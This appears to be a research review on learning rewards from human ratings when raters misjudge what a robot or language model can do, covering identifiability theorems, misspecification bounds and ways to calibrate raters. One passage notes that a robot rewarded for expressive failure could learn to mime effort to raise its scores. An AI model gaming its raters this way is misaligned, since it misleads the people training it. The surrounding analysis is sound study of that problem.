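
Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity favours these explanations, though we would normally dismiss them as silly and look for a simpler or more natural one. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation has to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The three explanations above add only a few instructions to that description, so they are close to the minimum length.

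A sensible explanation probably needs more detail. For example, anchoring is an effect in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. An explanation that accounts for it must specify how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this extra detail is needed but don't prove it, and they call the claim a conjecture. How short an explanation is also depends on the programming language used to write it.

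The argument doesn't rest entirely on the conjecture. Every explanation has a mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and reasons in reverse. The two differ only by two minus signs, so they are about equally simple in any reasonable language. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine even whether a rater likes or hates dry robots.

The question about wet robots and spilled coffee has the same problem, because a rater who reasons in reverse would answer it in reverse. The question worked only because we assumed that people tend to choose the outcomes they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and say that people must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want. This one is so mild that few developers would hesitate to make it, but the theorem shows that they must make some assumption of this kind and that no amount of data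 will confirm it.

### What a fixed formula settles

Gong and Zhang reply that the impossibility result applies when the rater's reasoning process is unknown. They write ratings as C(R, M), where R is the rater's reward function, M is the rater's belief about the robot and C is the reasoning process that turns them into ratings. If C can vary freely, any R will fit the ratings under some choice of C. Their algorithm, GeReL, fixes C in advance, so only R and M are unknown.

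This is a fair reply to the theorem, but it doesn't resolve the umbrella example, where the formula is fixed and two raters still give the same score. Gong and Zhang accept this, writing that having to learn the belief as well "only aggravates the issue" and that they know of no solution except to build in assumptions about which answers are likely. Lang and Forré give completeness conditions under which ratings determine the goal, but they take the beliefs as given.

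Some ambiguity remains even if everyone's beliefs are correct. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a known theorem that behaviour determines rewards only up to a "shaping" term. Roughly, a developer could subtract 5 points when the robot enters any hallway and add them back when it leaves, and the best behaviour would stay the same. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot acts in the world that the ratings were about.

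A system can be useful despite this ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google Maps learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, which improved its recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Travellers choose among real roads, often ones they know well, and the system recommends routes on the same roads. A rater who has never seen a robot hold an umbrella knows much less about the options than these travellers do.

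### Learning how people reason

A developer could try to learn the formula instead of fixing it in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline anyway. A program that assumes the student planned well might conclude that they like losing sleep over papers they submit late. If it knew how people misjudge the time such tasks take, it could work out that the student wanted to finish on time.

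The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator turns rewards into actions. Because of the impossibility result, they had to add assumptions, including that the demonstrator reasons the same way across similar tasks. They tried two ways to identify the goal. In one, they first trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards. In the other, they gave it no rewards but first trained it to imitate a perfect planner, which biased it toward inferring goals that the demonstrator pursued reasonably well.

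They tested both on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in small mazes where moves sometimes went astray. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, for instance. Others had false beliefs about how reliable their moves were, either overestimating it (overconfident) or underestimating it (underconfident). The table shows how much of the possible reward a robot earned by planning with the inferred goal.

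| Demonstrator | Assume perfect planning | Assume random errors | Learn from known rewards | Learn from near-perfect start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Underconfident | 88.0% | 74.7% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| Overconfident, with random errors | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Underconfident, with random errors | 86.7% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 92.4% |

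Learning did better on average, but it helped little with false beliefs. In the last four rows, learning with the near-perfect start beat the better of the two fixed assumptions by at most 2.2 points, and in one row it did slightly worse. Its main advantage was that nobody had to know beforehand whether the demonstrator made random errors.

The neural network also planned imprecisely, which lost more reward than learning the biases gained. With a perfect demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward and the learned planners about 87%. The exact planner recovered 97.5% even from the overconfident demonstrator, although it assumed that this demonstrator knew the real risks. This probably reflects how the mazes work more than how false beliefs affect learning. Shah and colleagues suggest that a program can do well in the mazes just by detecting which square the demonstrator heads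 for. That method would not work in the umbrella problem.

The researchers also removed the near-perfect start and let the network learn goals and reasoning together from scratch. It then predicted 72% of a perfect demonstrator's moves in new mazes, up from 64% with that start, but the goals it inferred earned only 2.6% of the possible reward. That figure was the same for all 12 demonstrators, so the network had probably learned almost nothing about what they wanted. A developer who tested only the predictions would still have chosen this version.

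### When the model of the rater is slightly wrong

As with the hovering robot hand, a small error in the assumed beliefs may cause only a small error in the inferred goal. Suppose someone steers a robot either to a nearby waypoint worth 1 point or to a distant goal worth 3, which the robot reaches half the time. The person thinks it gets there 60% of the time, so they value the attempt at 1.8 points and choose it 69% of the time. A program that assumes they know the real odds will estimate that the goal is worth 3.6 points. If the person instead believes the robot succeeds 90% of the time, the estimate rises to 5.4, since the error in the inferred value is proportional to the error in the belief.

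Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that however small the error in a program's model of a person's behaviour, the squared error in the inferred goal can exceed half the largest possible value. For example, a person might set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. They prefer low settings but are also oddly drawn to a very narrow range right next to 1, and the program's model of them is wrong only about that range. If the only recorded choice falls there, the program infers that they like high settings.

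Real people are unlikely to have quirks at exactly the points a developer happens to record. Hong and colleagues therefore also derive a milder bound:

average squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

The constant c measures how quickly a goal's fit to the evidence worsens as the goal gets further from the best-fitting one. The bound requires c to be above zero, which roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. The researchers found a nine-square grid where this plausible condition fails, because going up is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

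For false beliefs about dynamics, they add a limit on the divergence:

divergence ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward / (1 − γ)² × error in the believed probabilities

The two formulas guarantee that better models of raters' beliefs lower the limit on the error, but that limit can be very high. The researchers' test grid had five actions, a largest reward of 3 points and a γ of 0.98, so the belief error is multiplied by 75,000. A person who thinks the robot goes astray 29% of the time, when the truth is 30%, has a belief error of 0.02, which gives a limit of 1,500. The program was looking for a reward between 1 and 4, so its squared error could never exceed 9 anyway, and the guarantee rules out nothing unless c is in the hundreds.

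The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. On three grids, simulated people underestimated how often the robot went astray, and small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred goal. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. As the researchers moved the program's model of the players from near-perfect play towards how they actually played, the program's estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily. But the program had to find only one number in each experiment, and the analysis assumes that a single goal fits the data best, which rules out the umbrella problem from the start.

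Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, say this assumption fails in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the distance between two sets of rewards. Giving a dry robot +0.01 points is numerically close to giving it −0.01, but the two rewards encourage opposite behaviour. Rewards of +1 and +100 are far apart but can encourage the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure based on which policies each reward favours, and conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the goal.

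An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found that nearly all the usual models are sensitive to a wrong assumption about the dynamics. The umbrella example shows why. Suppose a rater who thinks the risk of a spill is 10% gives −1 to an umbrella in the sun. Every goal in the table fits this rating, because each one averages −1 at that risk.

| Value of a spill | Value of no spill | Average at 10% risk | At 11% | At 40% |
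|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | −1 | −1.1 | −4 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +8 | −2 | −1 | −0.9 | +2 |
| −1,000 | +110 | −1 | −12.1 | −334 |

If the real risk is 11%, the first three goals still nearly agree. This fits the paper's caveat that when the assumed dynamics are almost right, the behaviour will presumably be similar to what the person wanted. A one-point error in the risk causes a large disagreement only with an extreme goal like the last one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a developer can avoid some of these failures by considering only a limited set of goals, provided the set includes the true goal.

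The optimistic result from Hong and colleagues covers ordinary mistakes when one number is unknown, while the pessimistic result from Skalse and Abate concerns guarantees that hold for every possible goal. A developer who knows that spills are bad, and needs to learn only how bad, can expect something closer to the optimistic result. A developer who fits a large neural network to ratings has ruled out very few goals, so the pessimistic result is more relevant.

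### Two switches

So far, the aim has been to recover the rater's true reward function. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue in *Expectation Alignment* that this can be the wrong target when a person writes the reward themselves. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user is mistaken about which is which.

Suppose the left switch is the unsafe one, but the user believes it is safe. The user offers 1 point for pressing it, so the agent presses it and ends up in the unsafe state. Offering the point for the right switch would produce the result the user wants, but the user would reject that reward as a mistake. The user would also reject offering the same reward for both switches, since the agent might then press the one they think is unsafe. No reward that the user would accept guarantees the result they want.

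The example depends on the user attaching rewards to switch presses. If the user could offer a point for reaching the safe state, an agent that knew what its switches did would press the right one, and the user would not object. Asking about spilled coffee had the same advantage over rating the umbrella. But users do not always write rewards about outcomes, and they may leave out outcomes they think are impossible. Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a robot jumping onto a table.

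They therefore try to recover the user's expectations, meaning which states the agent should reach and which it should avoid. Their method relies on linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution under a set of linear constraints. The unknowns are x(s, a), which measure how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The best plan maximises

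Σ x(s, a) × r(s, a)

under the constraint that the agent can be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from somewhere else. The method then goes through these steps:

1. Using the dynamics the user believes in, find the highest total reward.
2. For each state, check whether any plan with that total visits it. If none does, the user may want the agent to avoid it.
3. For each state, check whether any plan with that total leaves it out. If none does, the user may want the agent to go there.
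4. Using the real dynamics, look for a plan that meets all these possible wishes, with a penalty for each one it breaks.
5. If the plan has to break some, ask the user about those states, and repeat step 4 with the answers.

Suppose a user rewards a robot for reaching the kitchen quickly and thinks the hallway is the only way there. All the plans the user considers best then go through the hallway and avoid the living room, but a cupboard is actually blocking the hallway. The robot can't tell whether the user cares about the route, so it asks whether it has to go through the hallway and whether it has to avoid the living room. If the answer to both is no, it goes through the living room.

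The researchers tested this on five kinds of grid, with up to 144 squares, using simulated users with false beliefs about things like obstacles, doors and puddles. The method needed an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions, depending on the grid, and took less than four minutes on average even on the slowest grid. Another method based on asking users questions solved none of the problems within half an hour.

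They also compared it with inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what its author wanted in the situations they had in mind. The version they tested broke between 0.9 and 6 of the user's expectations on average, while their own method is guaranteed to break none. The comparison isn't a fair test of the two ideas, because the researchers replaced the usual inference in inverse reward design with a shortcut that rewarded every state the user might want and penalised every state they might not want. This version also couldn't ask the user questions, so the comparison mostly shows that asking is better than guessing.

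A larger condition on the guarantee is that the user's beliefs about the dynamics, which steps 1 to 3 use, must already be known. Mechergui and Sreedharan justify this assumption by citing existing work on learning such beliefs. But the method of Reddy and colleagues requires known goals, and GeReL does not resolve the ambiguity that Gong and Zhang acknowledge.

The simulated users also answered every question correctly. A real user who thinks the hallway is the only way to the kitchen may well say yes when the robot asks whether it has to go there. The user would mean there is no other route, but the robot would record the hallway as something they want.

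## Correcting the rater's beliefs before collecting ratings

A developer who cannot work out raters' beliefs from their ratings can try to correct those beliefs before collecting ratings. In the umbrella example, suppose the developer tells raters that the umbrella causes a spill 40% of the time, and they believe it. The developer can then infer how much they mind spills from their score for an umbrella in the sun, and how much they mind a wet robot from their score for an umbrella in the rain.

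### Telling raters, or showing them

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the system's known limits before they start, such as gaps in the training data or a car's unusually poor turning circle. They acknowledge that raters may need technical knowledge to make sense of this information. For example, someone who learns how tightly a car can turn still has to work out which corners it can take.

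The other recommendation is to alternate rating with training and show raters the system's current behaviour before each new round. This keeps their beliefs up to date and may also let them see the effects of their earlier choices. It adds little work, because the developer only has to run the current policy and record it. Dandekar and colleagues have not tried either recommendation in a full training run, but in their driving study a single video shifted people's preferences.

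A developer who wanted bolder ratings could get them by showing raters only the system's successes. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibration from manipulation by whether the examples represent what the system really does, and they recommend showing unfiltered samples from the current policy. The videos in their study would fail this test if used to train raters. One showed flawless driving and the other showed a car drifting across lanes and crashing, so they could not both have been typical of the same car.

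Even a fair sample can mislead if failures are rare. If a car fails in 5% of runs, about 60% of raters who watch ten random runs will see no failures, and the rest will see a failure rate of at least 10%. A rater would have to watch 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The developer could also tell raters the failure rate, or choose more informative examples.

### Showing the moments that matter

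Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, chose the examples deliberately. A critical state is a situation in which the choice of action makes a large difference:

best Q − average Q > t

Q is the robot's estimate of the return from each action, the average covers all the available actions, and t is a threshold that the developer sets. In the vacuum robot's hallway, docking is worth 0, stopping −0.5 and driving into the living room −1, so the gap is 0.5. In the middle of the bedroom, where every direction is equally good, the gap is 0. With a threshold of 0.3, the owner would see what the robot does in the hallway but not in the bedroom.

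If the robot wrongly expects 2 points from the living room, the gap in the hallway grows to 1.5, and the owner sees the robot choose the hardwood. An owner who knows that the wheels slip on hardwood will spot the mistake, but others will see nothing wrong unless the clip continues until the wheels slip. Huang and colleagues assume that viewers are experts at the task, and say that the main drawback of their method is how much it requires of viewers.

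In the main experiment, 60 people judged two policies for a simulated self-driving car. One had trained for 10,000 iterations, and the other had trained for 3,000 and failed in a few simple traffic situations. A third of the participants saw ten critical states for each policy, a third saw a one-minute recording and a third saw random moments. Everyone then said how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the worse policy (p = 0.001). Their trust ratings also favoured the better policy, but that difference was not significant.

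This result is some evidence against the advice to show representative behaviour, since the random moments were representative but did not help people tell the policies apart. Crash statistics would not have helped much either, because the better policy crashed once every 700 steps and the worse one once every 640. But critical states also made people more willing to leave either policy in control, which may not have been justified. A developer could use critical states to show where a system goes wrong, and a random sample or a failure rate to show how often it does.

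Seeing an AI succeed does not always convince people. In an earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues, 72 people judged policies for the video game Pong. Almost half of those who had seen a policy handle the critical moments correctly still wanted to take over from it at a similar moment.

Both experiments measured trust and decisions to intervene, not the quality of ratings. But deciding to intervene is similar to correcting the shape-sorting robot arm, and some systems learn from corrections.

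### Robots that act out their limits

A robot that can't lift a heavy cup may simply stop, which leaves an onlooker to guess what it was trying to do and why it failed. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed movements that make both clear. The robot keeps its hand on the cup and plans a movement that minimises

mismatch with the movement the hand would have made + (1/λ) × jerkiness

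where λ sets how much smoothness matters. Because the hand can't move, the elbow, shoulder and base imitate what it would have done. When the cup is too heavy, the robot raises its elbow.

In the main study, 120 people watched a simulated robot fail at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup or opening a locked cabinet. Of those who saw the new movements, 95% ranked the correct goal first, compared with 60% of those who saw the robot repeat its failed action. The average rank of the true cause among five options improved from 3.0 to 2.0. This result is better than it sounds because another option, that the robot was too weak, was also plausible.

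This study measured beliefs directly, but it also found that people considered the more expressive robot more trustworthy and a better teammate. During training, raters might therefore score a failed attempt higher because the robot acted out its difficulty, and the robot could learn to mime effort. A developer could avoid this by using such movements only to teach raters, not in the clips they score. The method also requires the robot to detect that it has failed, and Kwon and colleagues say that the method cannot express problems with grasping or perception.

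### Summaries of a policy

Policy summaries use a few examples to convey how an agent behaves in general. Viewers have to infer the rest, and they may infer different things. Suppose a clip shows the vacuum robot turning back from a hardwood room. One viewer infers that it turns back to avoid getting stuck, and expects it to avoid deep rugs as well. Another expects it to turn back only from rooms that look similar.

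*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) compared summaries designed for these two ways of reasoning. In simulations, a summary designed for one way of reasoning worked less well for a viewer who reasoned the other way. In an experiment with people, viewers reasoned differently in different contexts, so a developer can't assume that one set of clips will give every rater the same belief.

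Researchers have tested several ways of choosing what to show people about an agent. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares, with 82 participants, how well different clips convey an agent's abilities and limits, such as clips of frequent situations, rare situations and situations where the agent was uncertain. *I Don't Think So* (2021) instead shows where two agents would act differently, and asks people which of them plays the video game Frogger better. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) applies a similar idea to robots that move through crowds. *From Actions to Words* (2025) compares written summaries with videos, and tests whether people can match each summary to the right agent.

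These experiments test people's beliefs about agents, but not the feedback they would give. Comparisons between agents also leave out how often each one succeeds, which a rater needs to know. A person may correctly see that one car overtakes better than another without knowing whether the better car succeeds more than half the time, which determines whether it should try.

### Lessons about a language model

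Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked which of a language model's weaknesses are worth teaching. For a group of similar questions, they calculated

coverage = errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / right answers in the group

They looked for groups of questions with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which means that the model gets at least one question in three wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems sorted by topic, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%. Teaching raters about that weakness would tell them nothing about the other 89% of GPT-4o's errors. Sorting the problems differently might reveal more patterns, but there may be fewer patterns of this kind to teach raters as models improve.

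The researchers asked 20 people whether they would rely on a model for each of 20 questions, before and after a lesson on its strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen became better at predicting the model's failures, and the average improvement was large, at 0.88 standard deviations. But everyone answered the same questions twice, and there was no comparison group without the lesson, so practice may explain part of the gain.

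The lesson also made some predictions worse. Accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions of the model's weaknesses to questions those descriptions did not fit. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. The researchers had first tried online workers, but even after rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six to have understood the task. Companies that hire raters online could have the same difficulty.

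A lesson for raters should include the model's success rate, because a rule without one can introduce a new error. One of the paper's examples is the rule "do not use the LLM for linear equations in one variable". A model with an error ratio of 0.5 (one wrong answer for every two right ones) still gets two questions in three right. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and declining 0, an attempt scores +0.33 on average, and an informed rater prefers it to declining 58% of the time. A rater who takes the rule to mean that the model always fails prefers the attempt only 27% of the time, and those ratings train the model to decline.

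Using a model is not a reliable substitute for being taught about it. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people predicted how strongly a chatbot would show various traits, then talked to it for ten minutes. Their predictions became less accurate after the conversation. According to the title, showing people information about the model's internal activations did help. The study concerned traits rather than skills, but it suggests that showing raters some typical output between rounds may not correct their beliefs about what the model can do.

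A short message can sometimes help. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, people who saw language models presented as machines relied less on answers that contradicted themselves. Morabito and colleagues, who found that oversold models kept higher ratings, suggest hiding which model people are rating, or measuring people's expectations and adjusting for them. Hiding the name removes the effect of a model's reputation if raters don't recognise its style. Raters would still need a list of the model's tools to judge claims such as "I ran the code".

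### Making ratings depend less on beliefs

Another option is to have raters count only the points earned within a clip. They then don't need to predict what happens next, so a false prediction doesn't distort their ratings. The owner who thinks the vacuum robot can clean hardwood would then have no preference between the docking clip and the hardwood clip, instead of choosing the docking clip only 12% of the time.

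Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to rate by partial return, as in this example, or by regret, so that their ratings would better match the formula the learning program assumes. They used the delivery van grid and compared each intervention with a control group. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched each formula, first in the control group and then in the group they tried to steer towards it.

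| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret | Usable if the true reward is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% | No |
| Teach the formula on the same task | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% | Not for the lessons |
| Teach the formula on a different task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% | Yes |
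| Change the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% | Yes |

Displaying the numbers worked well even though nobody told participants to use them. But a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward, so they would not need ratings.

In the lessons, people learned to calculate either partial return or regret and practised on 18 pairs of clips, 12 of them with feedback. When they learned on the van grid and then rated a spaceship game with different rewards, only the partial return lessons still worked. People who had learned regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect the calculation tired them. The control group's choices also matched regret fairly well already, which left less room for improvement.

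Rewording the question is the easiest of these interventions. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect. A later test with random tunnels also did not move people significantly towards the intended formula.

The smaller experiments need repeating. The statistical tests counted every choice separately, but each group had only nine or ten people, so one or two unusual participants could have strongly influenced the results. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people in the question experiment for failing checks of attention or understanding. In the experiment with lessons on the same task, they excluded nine of 19 people from the control group but only one of 11 from the regret group. The regret lessons may therefore have improved people's understanding of the task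 as well as changing how they rated.

Unlike most work on showing people what an agent can do, these experiments tested the quality of feedback by training reward functions on it. Most interventions led to better rewards, but teaching partial return on the same task did not. Too few clips ended at different times, so training could not correct rewards that were all too high or too low by the same amount. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with different end times improved the results.

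All the participants had learned how the van really moved, so nobody has tested whether this approach protects ratings from false beliefs. In theory, partial return should help and regret could make the problem worse, because a rater who tries harder to identify the best decision relies more on what they believe the machine can do. But partial return felt less natural. People rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned on a 7-point scale, giving partial return 4.2 and regret 6.3.

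For a chatbot, a developer could ask which answer would be more useful if the conversation ended there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered a similar question for the van but did not use it. Asked this, the rater who expected a finished app would choose the working script over the outline 88% of the time instead of 12%, because the script is worth 3 points now and the outline only 1. But raters would also mark down answers that are useful because of what follows, such as a request for a missing detail.

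### Raters who expect failure

Teaching raters about a system's faults could make them too pessimistic. The gridworld experiment by Dandekar and colleagues gives an idea of how much that could reduce the trained agent's performance. The table shows the average return of agents trained on the choices of simulated raters who expected different amounts of noise (random moves).

| Noise the rater expects | Agent with no noise | Agent with 10% noise | Agent with 30% noise | Agent with 50% noise |
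|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| 30% | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

Expecting 30% noise from an agent that has none loses 6.2 points, while expecting none from an agent with 30% noise loses only 0.4. On this grid, teaching raters to overestimate a good agent's faults could do more harm than leaving them overconfident about a poor one. The pattern would not hold everywhere, since it depends on how much the agent gains from taking risks and loses from failing.

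Low expectations may also make raters less demanding. In the experiment with the shape-sorting arm, people left more of the poorly performing robot's failures uncorrected. Those people had formed their own impressions of the arm, but raters told in advance that a system is weak might respond the same way.

Telling raters accurately what a system can do now may still be a mistake if the system could improve. Suppose the car behind the lorry overtakes successfully 40% of the time today, but would reach 80% with practice. Raters who watch its current attempts will mostly prefer that it stay behind the lorry. If training follows their preference, the car never practises and misses the 0.6 points per lorry that it could eventually have earned. Showing raters its behaviour again before the next round would not help, because its overtaking would not have improved.

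The developer could instead tell raters to assume that the car will reach 80%, although Dandekar and colleagues acknowledge that performance after training is hard to predict. If the car never improves, it will lose 0.2 points per lorry, as it did with the overconfident raters. If we ignore the points lost to failures during practice, the instruction is worth giving when training has more than a one-in-four chance of succeeding. Raters would then rely on the developer's forecast instead of their own, so the developer should tell them that it is a forecast and show them what the car can do today.
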